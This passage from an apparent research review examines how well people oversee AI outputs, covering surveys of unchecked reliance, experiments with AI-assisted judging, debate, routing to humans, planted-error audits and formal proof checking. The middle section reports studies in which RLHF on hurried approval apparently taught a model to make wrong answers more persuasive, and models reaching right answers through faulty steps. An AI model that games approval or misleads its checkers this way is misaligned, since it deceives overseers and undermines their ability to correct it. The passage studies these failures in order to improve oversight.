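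The workers reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples, and less often when they had more confidence in the AI. In a logistic regression, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds of critical thinking (coefficient −0.69). For a worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task (odds of 1.5 to 1), one more point of confidence would lower that chance to about 43% (0.75 to 1). Workers reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's output. Their general trust in AI had no detectable effect once the model included their confidence in it for the particular task.

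The direction of causation is uncertain, as in the fact-checking study, and the measure covers more than checking. Participants counted writing a better prompt or changing the tone of an email as critical thinking, and Lee and colleagues had shown them examples of critical thinking beforehand. Most importantly, nobody examined the work itself, so we can't tell from the answers whether people skipped a check because the AI was reliable at that task or skipped one that would have caught a serious error.

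A survey like this can collect reasons that a log of approvals would not show. Of the 319 participants, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and 55 said the task was trivial. Fifty-eight described difficulty inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject well enough, and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they could lose their job if they missed it, which left little time to think about the AI's answers.

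A much larger survey, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), asked employees directly about unchecked use. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to *An untameable beast*, a Bailiwick Express news report. Of the employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, including 24% who said they did so rarely and 42% who said they did so sometimes or more often. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports the 66% as the share who "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy", which makes the behaviour sound more habitual than the breakdown shows. These figures are shares of employees, not of outputs that go unchecked. The true figures may be higher, since people tend to understate behaviour that looks bad, even in anonymous surveys.

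Employees who trusted AI more also reported less critical engagement with it, in line with Lee and colleagues. Employees with some AI training were more likely than others to say they engaged critically most of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). They may really do both, or training may make people better at recognising their own lapses, in which case a well-trained workforce could look more careless in a survey than an untrained one.

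Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports the same percentage for something different. It found that American workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. That figure measures editing rather than checking, since the pension fund's analyst could spend an hour confirming a figure in the accounts and then leave it unchanged.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 software developers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99% had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. So nearly all of them had received the kind of feedback that led the interviewees to start checking again, but most still didn't read everything. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents'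 code. Mitchell and colleagues quote a complaint that supervising coding agents is "stultifying".

These complaints about the burden of checking have some support from measured behaviour, since *Waypoint* cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of session time. Overseers' reports of their own safeguards are harder to trust. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but such a rule does little if people approve almost everything, as Claude Code's users did with 97% of its prompts.

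### Skipping checks on purpose

Many users say they choose to skip checks when an error would do little harm, and that they check properly when it matters. One of the 36 programmers explained that the tasks "felt low stakes, so I did not feel the need" to try harder. Microsoft Research similarly interprets its own survey as a sign that people review low-stakes work less critically and naturally evaluate more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

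The defence is reasonable in principle and consistent with the rule for when to check. Some of the data fit it, since 55 of Lee and colleagues' participants said their task was trivial, and the thoroughness ratings suggest that people know when they are putting in less effort. The programmers also had no customers to let down, so they might have caught more defects in their own projects.

But a programmer who had knowingly skimped on checking should have been less sure of the result, and in 79% of the cases where the defect remained, the programmers were confident or very confident. Most had also made some extra effort to check, which they would probably not have done if they had decided the task wasn't worth it. A deliberate choice to check less doesn't explain the reasons people give in surveys very well either. More of Lee and colleagues' participants mentioned trust in the AI than mentioned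 trivial tasks, and lack of time or knowledge can stop someone from checking even important work. One participant, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, "just never thought about" whether to examine the result.

A deliberate choice to skip checks can also rest on a bad estimate. Users can often judge how much harm an error would do, but they have to infer how likely an error is from the ones they have noticed. Suppose an agent's code has a silent defect 5% of the time and a programmer notices 39% of these defects, as these programmers did. She would estimate the error rate at about 2%, which could reasonably lead her to skip checks that were worth making.

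None of these studies varied the stakes, so the evidence that people check properly when it matters is almost entirely self-reported. Researchers could test the claim by planting the same defects in work that the same people consider important and in work they consider trivial.

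## Experiments in which people oversee AI with AI help

Developers often train models on what people approve, so approving answers that merely look right can teach a model to produce more of them. Developers hope AI can help people judge answers better by finding evidence, criticising an answer or arguing the opposite side. Such help is worth having only if people who use it do better than they would by accepting every answer. That gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake.

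### How a human judgement becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly. Suppose the pension fund's system learned from the analyst's approvals, and she approved every figure that matched the accounts. Whenever a company's debt hadn't changed, the system would get the same reward for copying last year's figure as for reading the right line. If she approved figures because the steps sounded confident, the system would learn to write confident-sounding steps.

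In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when training rewards only the answer. They trained versions of one language model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. One version generated many solutions to each problem and learned from those that ended in the right number. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%), but human annotators found mistakes in the steps behind 19.8% of the first version's right answers and 11.4% of the second's. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then doubled it because "there are 2 days in a day".

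Those error rates are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% counting only solutions that both annotators faulted, and 31.7% and 18.0% counting solutions that at least one faulted.

People may not have to label every step to close this gap. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether solutions reached the right answer, yet its scores matched people's labels of the steps more often (85%) than the answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that good steps were easier for the model to recognise than right answers. Using this reward model in training, instead of rewarding right answers directly, cut the share of right answers with faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to the right answer. The AI graders that accepted flawed steps once they were shown a right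 answer are another reason for caution.

### Training a model on the approval of hurried judges

A model trained on approval might also learn to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's outputs from before and after such training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

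| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely improved. On the reading task with ratings of similar answers, people misjudged 58.5% of all outputs after training, which is worse than tossing a coin. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not put in less effort. Some wrong programs still passed every test they wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

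Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The human ratings still show that people in a hurry can approve most of a persuasive model's wrong answers, but the study is no longer good evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

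### When people do worse than the model they are checking

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without its help. The result suggested that ordinary conversation might be enough for people to catch a model's errors.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On factual exam questions, people who got the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who got the wrong one sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern doesn't prove the explanation, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from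 a second task, on reading comprehension.

Someone can outperform a model this way without judging an argument. Suppose the analyst knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, she will be right 80% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, she will be right 99.2% of the time, so her advantage shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.2.

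Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each of 192 people recruited online got four questions with two possible answers each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first and then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

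Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversations and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so on average participants would have done better to accept its direct answer every time. After the conversations, they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly and 37.5% of those it had answered wrongly.

Even that 37.5%, or 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, overstates how well their questioning worked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation without clearly contradicting itself later. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently chose the opposite of what they intended. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the model's errors, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from what the model told them.

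For questions with two possible answers, a person outperforms a model that is right with probability p when:

share of wrong answers she corrects × (1 − p) > share of right answers she rejects × p

In every 100 questions, these participants corrected about 9 wrong answers and rejected about 13 right ones, so they finished 4 points below the model. At the same rates, they would outperform a model only if it was right less than about 68% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would correct 2 wrong answers and reject 17 right ones. People would presumably defer more to a model they knew was that accurate, but then they would also correct fewer of its mistakes.

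### Seeing a case for both answers

Before questioning the model, half of the participants read an argument it had written for each of the two answers. This made them less inclined to follow the model. On average, the odds they gave its original answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, and apparently no less accurate when it was right. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

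Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group outperformed the model. Any benefit would also shrink as the model improved. If the whole 4-point difference came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, people with the arguments corrected about 16 more of every 100 wrong answers. At the same rate, the arguments would raise accuracy by 0.8 points for a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

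### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Participants in that experiment couldn't look anything up, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second one that made checking easier. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, but participants again knew only that it was right most of the time.

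They were right 74% of the time. That is roughly as accurate as accepting every answer unchecked, though the research took about 1,700 hours in total if everyone spent the suggested 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research, and they were right 73% of the time. On the problems GPT-4 had answered wrongly, the extra questions made no significant difference to accuracy. This may be because many of the questions were unhelpful, as experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

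Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave, in which they were paid $15 extra for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe. They suspect that participants grew more confident whenever they confirmed any claim in the answer, even one that had no bearing on the choice.

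One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in only one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Someone who confirmed that the AI had translated "at the funeral" correctly would have learned nothing about which sentence was better. Similarly, the analyst could confirm the company's name and the currency in a set of accounts and learn nothing about whether the system had used the right year.

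Besides confirmation bias, another possible explanation is that easily found web pages were also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Participants did move towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong, so their research had some value.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, but its results suggest that people's research could be more useful if they do it before seeing the AI's answer. If such a researcher's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two would agree on about 62% of the questions and be right on 89% of those. An organisation could send the questions they disagreed on to an expert. In practice the two would probably share some mistakes, so the answers they agreed on would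 be right less often than that.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

People can also improve on a model by checking only the answers it is most likely to get wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from replies by the company's Gemini chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of verdicts matching that answer as its confidence.

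The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, so having those people overrule the AI wherever they disagreed would have made the results worse. But the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident.

The researchers therefore accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of several people for the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. The gain across the whole set was:

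(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, from 87.7% when deferring to the model. The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

Routing can't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 doubtful sentences. More than half of its errors were therefore in sentences that no person would have reviewed.

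### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the AI's work helped people with the doubtful sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

Raters with no help were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. When they saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. Neither adding the AI's confidence nor paying raters a bonus for accuracy prevented this drop. Showing the verdict and confidence without any reasoning also made people less accurate where the AI was wrong. The researchers call these losses overreliance, since the raters would have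 done better on those sentences with no help.

Showing raters just the search results and selected quotations was the only kind of help that improved overall accuracy by more than chance could easily explain. Their overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences was 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for people with no help. They were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 64.0% of those it had judged wrongly. Because they saw no verdict, they had to decide for themselves what the quotations showed.

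Routing still seems to have been necessary because raters would be expected to outperform the AI on the doubtful sentences but not overall. By the rule for outperforming a model, unaided raters at these rates would outperform an AI that was right less than about 68% of the time, and raters with the evidence would outperform one that was right less than about 76% of the time. The AI was right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences and 87.7% of sentences overall. The comparison is approximate because people may do better on the sentences that are easy for the AI.

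The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. When these people judged the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. This was 2 percentage points higher than when unaided people judged them, with about 29% fewer errors than the AI made alone.

Much of that extra improvement may have come from practice, though. Anyone from the earlier experiments could take part in the round with evidence, whereas the 89.3% for unaided people came from the first round. When the researchers later compared practised raters, accuracy with routing was 90.5% with the evidence and 90.3% without it. In that comparison, showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

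The case for routing is therefore stronger than the case for showing people evidence, although hiding the AI's verdict does seem to protect them from its mistakes. The fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. People recruited online might do better than a current model on fewer sentences.

### Debate between AIs

According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the hope behind debate is that exposing a flaw in a false claim may be easier than verifying a true one. If so, the AI arguing for the right answer would have an advantage, and a human judge could decide questions she couldn't answer alone.

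Early results with human judges were mixed. Jain and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues trained AI debaters to be persuasive and found that debate helped both people and weaker AI models identify right answers, compared with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer.

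That comparison made debate look better than it might in ordinary use. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred to it would be right only half the time. If debate let people reach the right answer 80% of the time, they would easily outperform that judge but do worse than someone who accepted every answer from a model that was right 90% of the time. In their 2025 work on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed people who only consulted a modern frontier model arguing for the answer it had chosen.

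In the debate condition of Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters saw the fact-checker argue for both verdicts. They were right on 64.9% of the doubtful sentences, slightly less often than people with no help. The AI did not mislead them when its main verdict was wrong, but it did not help them when that verdict was right. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other help in the study. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the participants who benefited from seeing both sides could also question the model afterwards, which may have kept them more engaged.

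More recent studies reach different conclusions about who should judge debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. GPT-4o did about as well (69.8%), and AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more favourable to human judges. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, its accuracy was no different after debate than after consultancy.

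If people do correct their beliefs through debate when weaker models don't, that is a good reason not to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones. But it doesn't settle whether debate is better than deferring to a model that is usually right, since someone who starts with a false belief could also correct it by accepting the model's answer.

Most of these experiments also score only the judge's final choice. As *FindTheFlaws* points out, researchers have paid far less attention to whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found its real flaw. A judge who rejects a wrong answer because the other side wrote more fluently gets the same score as one who found the false step. The datasets in *FindTheFlaws* mark the errors, so researchers can tell these judges apart. But the datasets focus on errors serious enough to make the conclusion wrong, so they are less useful for testing whether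 a debate would expose flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

The evidence that AI can help people find flaws is better when the AI looks for them directly. *FindTheFlaws* describes a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people who read AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. But the summaries were much easier to check than expert work. An AI critic that finds flaws well may also leave its human partner with little to add. Jain and colleagues cite research in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

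## Designing spot-checks that test the reasoning

Even with help from an AI critic, people can check only some of a busy system's outputs. Their organisation has to choose how many to check and how closely, and it can calculate how likely each choice is to reveal a problem.

### How many checks it takes to find a flaw

Suppose that a share p of outputs rests on flawed reasoning, and that a checker who examines a flawed output reports the flaw with probability d, her detection rate. A check of one randomly chosen output finds a flaw with probability p × d. If the checks are independent, the chance that n of them all find nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ, so:

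P(at least one flaw found) = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 2% of outputs are flawed and the checker never misses a flaw, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 150 checks. If she catches only 13.6% of flaws, that chance falls to about 34%, and she would need about 1,100 checks to get back to 95%. The 13.6% is the rate at which testers refused the planted dangerous command in Anthropic's study, used here only for illustration. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3 / (pd) checks, where p is the share of outputs that are flawed and d is the share of flaws the checker catches.

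Doubling the detection rate therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of checks. A manager who asks for twice as many checks in the same time may halve the detection rate and gain nothing.

The detection rate is also an average over different kinds of flaw. If half the flaws are contradictions, which the checker always catches, and half are missing steps, which she never catches, her detection rate is 50%. The formula correctly gives her chance of finding at least one flaw, but a larger sample won't help her find missing steps. Doing the calculation separately for each kind of flaw is safer.

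Checking only the answers has the same weakness. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs rest on flawed reasoning, and 12 of those still have the right answer. Someone who compares all 1,000 answers with the truth will find only the other eight. For flawed reasoning behind right answers, d is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of finding any, however large n is.

Answer checks are more useful when the checker picks cases where a faulty method would give a wrong answer, such as companies that have refinanced. But she has to suspect a particular shortcut before she can choose cases that expose it.

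### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

Checkers can't work out their detection rate from real flaws, because they don't know which ones they missed. Even if someone else knows, there may be too few flaws to measure the rate reliably. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates this with 1,000 outputs, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so one miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

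Planting errors solves both problems. The organisation takes some sound outputs, puts a known flaw in each and mixes them with ordinary work. The share of planted flaws that checkers report is an estimate of d. It can then correct the count of real flaws for the ones they missed:

estimated share flawed = share found to be flawed / estimated detection rate

Suppose the fund's analysts check 500 ordinary outputs and find real flaws in six, or 1.2%. They also report 24 of 40 planted flaws, or 60%. The corrected estimate is 1.2% / 0.6 = 2%, so probably about ten of the 500 outputs had real flaws and the analysts missed four of them.

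This estimate is rough. Catching 24 of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The count of six real flaws adds even more uncertainty. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the true share could be from 0.7% to 4.4%.

Someone also has to confirm each reported flaw. In Park and colleagues' moral-judgement experiment, when the verdict was correct, participants reported 55% of contradictions but also objected to 4% of sound reasoning. If 20 of 1,000 outputs contained contradictions, reviewers with the same rates would report 11 of those and 39 of the sound outputs. An organisation that accepted all 50 reports and divided by 55% to account for missed contradictions would conclude that 9% of its outputs were flawed, when the true figure was 2%.

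### False threats in airport baggage

Airports plant fake threats on a large scale. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. When the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows her whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.

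*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of records from a European airport, with 728 screeners and 1.2 million planted threats, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many planted threats a screener must see before her score reflects her skill more than luck. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people.

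About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A score with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 planted threats on average. The number needed rose over the four years because screeners found more of the planted threats and their scores became harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or begun to recognise the images.

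The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of test. Screeners who scored higher on planted threats were more likely to find the real items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of planted threats to find 90% of real ones.

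If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, the estimated detection rate will be too high, and the corrected estimate of the share of outputs that are flawed will be too low. If the fund's analysts caught 60% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones, the best estimate would be that 3% of outputs are flawed, not 2%.

Some planted threats are easier to find because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners a set of real planted images. In about one in six, the threat was oddly aligned with the objects around it, like a bomb lying at an angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt lay straight. Screeners found these threats more easily. The researchers estimated that without such images, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of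 11.7%, so the effect was small.

Flaws planted in written reasoning could be easier to spot than real ones. Park and colleagues created contradictions by reversing the claim in one step and leaving the rest unchanged. A model that makes a real mistake may carry it through all the later steps, so that nothing else in the reasoning contradicts it. Organisations can reduce this problem by planting copies of real flaws found in earlier work, though these will still be the kinds of flaw that people can find.

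### Whether planting errors makes people better at finding real ones

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in no more than 10% of images, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. If most of an AI's reasoning is sound, overseers face the same difficulty in finding the flaws.

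*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. A correct verdict seems to have had a similar effect on Park and colleagues' participants, who became slower to object. Among the combined studies, smaller ones tended to find larger effects, so the average effect is probably somewhat inflated.

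The shift was larger in studies where people were told after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. The analyst got much the same feedback from her twelve correct figures. But the studies with and without feedback may also have differed in other ways.

Planted targets can offset some of this effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. The students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets when the researchers planted extra ones and 68.0% when they didn't. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. Planting targets didn't make them inspect more shapes on images without a target.

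In another of the experiments, all the planted targets were the same letter. Students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. An organisation that plants only contradictions may therefore get checkers who are good at finding contradictions but still overlook missing steps.

AI checkers can have the same problem. Park and colleagues' AI judge caught 98% of contradictions and 99% of invented details when it had definitions of both flaws and of missing premises. When they told it to look specifically for missing premises, those rates fell to 82% and 80%. They point out that a checker's success in catching an error depends partly on whether the person in charge already suspects that kind of error.

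Planted errors also take up time that people could spend on real work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways to use the same amount of labour in a laboratory simulation of breast screening. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved was spent on planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%.

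With the more realistic images, planting led people to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their participants were not radiologists, and airports plant far fewer threats, so lighter planting might work better. But in an earlier study, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, again with more false alarms.

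The evidence that planted errors can measure how well people check is stronger than the evidence that they help people check better. Both come from people looking for objects in images, and reading an argument may be different.

### Training, deciding first and accountability

Letting people see the system fail before they rely on it can also raise the detection rate. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in a 2008 experiment with a simulated process plant. During training, some participants saw the diagnostic aid make mistakes, while the others only heard that it could. Later, those who had seen it fail checked more of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses. The experiment was small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

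Organisations can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these three groups were less likely to accept wrong advice than people who were shown the advice with an explanation straight away.

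The designs that reduced overreliance the most were also the ones people liked least. They helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't. An organisation that lets its staff choose their tools might therefore lose the benefit, especially for those who need it most. Deciding first also means doing much of the task by hand, which is practical for a sample of cases but would defeat the purpose of using AI if done for every case.

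Holding people accountable has helped in some experiments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who saw themselves as accountable checked the aid's output more. Personality could explain some of that difference, since conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

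In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a judgement, and when their audience is well informed and has views they don't know. Being accountable only for results helped less. A supervisor who asks an analyst which pages she opened gives her a reason to test the steps behind a right figure, which she lacks if she has to answer only for wrong ones. None of the studies in the review measured whether people caught flawed reasoning behind right answers, so applying the finding to spot-checks is an inference.

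Trials with language models add only a few possible remedies, such as telling people how their earlier work turned out or showing them evidence without the AI's verdict. Those trials counted wrong answers or faulty code, so they don't show which remedy would best help people find flawed reasoning when the answer is right.

### Audits that nobody has tested

Some organisations might check only the outputs on which two AI systems disagree. This could save a lot of time, but two systems that agree on the answer may both have used bad reasoning, or even the same shortcut. Comparing their steps would be more useful. If one system took a company's debt from this year's accounts and the other from last year's, a person should look at the case even though the figures match. No trial seems to have established how well this works, so an organisation that tries it should also check a random sample of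 the cases where the systems agree.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether people understand work that AI has done for them. An independent auditor chooses a piece of AI research or development and questions the people responsible for it for, say, ninety minutes. Those people can use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. If they don't understand the work well enough, any release that depends on it has to wait until they do.

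The proposal includes a calculation of how many audits this would take. If teams would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 randomly chosen ones have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. This assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only half the time, 17 audits would reveal a failure about 90% of the time, and it would take 35 to reach 99%.

Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and no trial has tested whether they would improve oversight. They would probably discourage people from approving work they haven't read. But a team can understand a method thoroughly and still not notice that it is wrong, so the audits would have to be used alongside checks of the reasoning.

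### Replacing the reader with a proof checker

In some fields, a computer can check every step of an argument. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel checks every step equally strictly, no matter how often the author has been right before.

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann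 Hypothesis* (2026).

A person who spent five seconds on each line would need almost 12 working years to read the proof. Spot-checks would not be enough, because one invalid step can ruin a proof. If a single line were wrong, a random sample of 1,100 lines would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of including it. A proof lacks the robustness that Chen, Kalai and Xi's argument for sampling requires, so the computer has to check all of it.

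People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some known exceptions, the zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is one half. Stating this in Lean takes only a few lines, but those lines rely on definitions elsewhere, including the one for the zeta function. If one of those definitions were wrong, Lean's kernel could correctly accept a proof of a different theorem.

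Such mistakes can be subtle. By convention, dividing a number by zero in Lean gives zero, so a careless statement about a ratio may be true for a reason its author never intended. People also need to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions, which Lean can list, and leaves no steps unproved. These checks still require reading far less than 17 million lines.

Most work can't be formally verified because nobody can state precisely what would make it correct. A computer can verify that a company's debts add up, but not that the accounts are honest. It could also take an accountant's judgement to decide whether a loan counts as due within two years if the bank may recall it early. Anyone translating that question into formal language would still have to make the judgement when defining the terms.

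A simple program could still do parts of the work. It could confirm that each number in the AI's steps appears on the page cited, that the page comes from this year's accounts, and that the sum is right. This would have caught the error behind the analyst's thirtieth figure, as long as the AI named the accounts it used in its steps.

### A plan for 200 hours of checking

Suppose the pension fund's system produces 3,000 debt figures a quarter, and the team has 200 hours to check them. The program just described tests all 3,000 first, and the team then looks for what the program can't detect. The detection rates below are invented, and the team would have to replace them with its own.

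The team uses two kinds of check. In a short check (15 minutes), an analyst opens the cited pages and tests whether each supports the step that relies on it. In a full check (an hour), she works out the company's debt from the accounts before she sees the AI's figure, then looks for anything the AI's reasoning steps left out.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short checks of randomly chosen figures | 400 | 15 | 100 |
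| Short checks of planted errors | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Full checks of randomly chosen figures | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Full checks of planted errors | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Full checks of companies that refinanced | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Writing planted errors | 40 | 15 | 10 |
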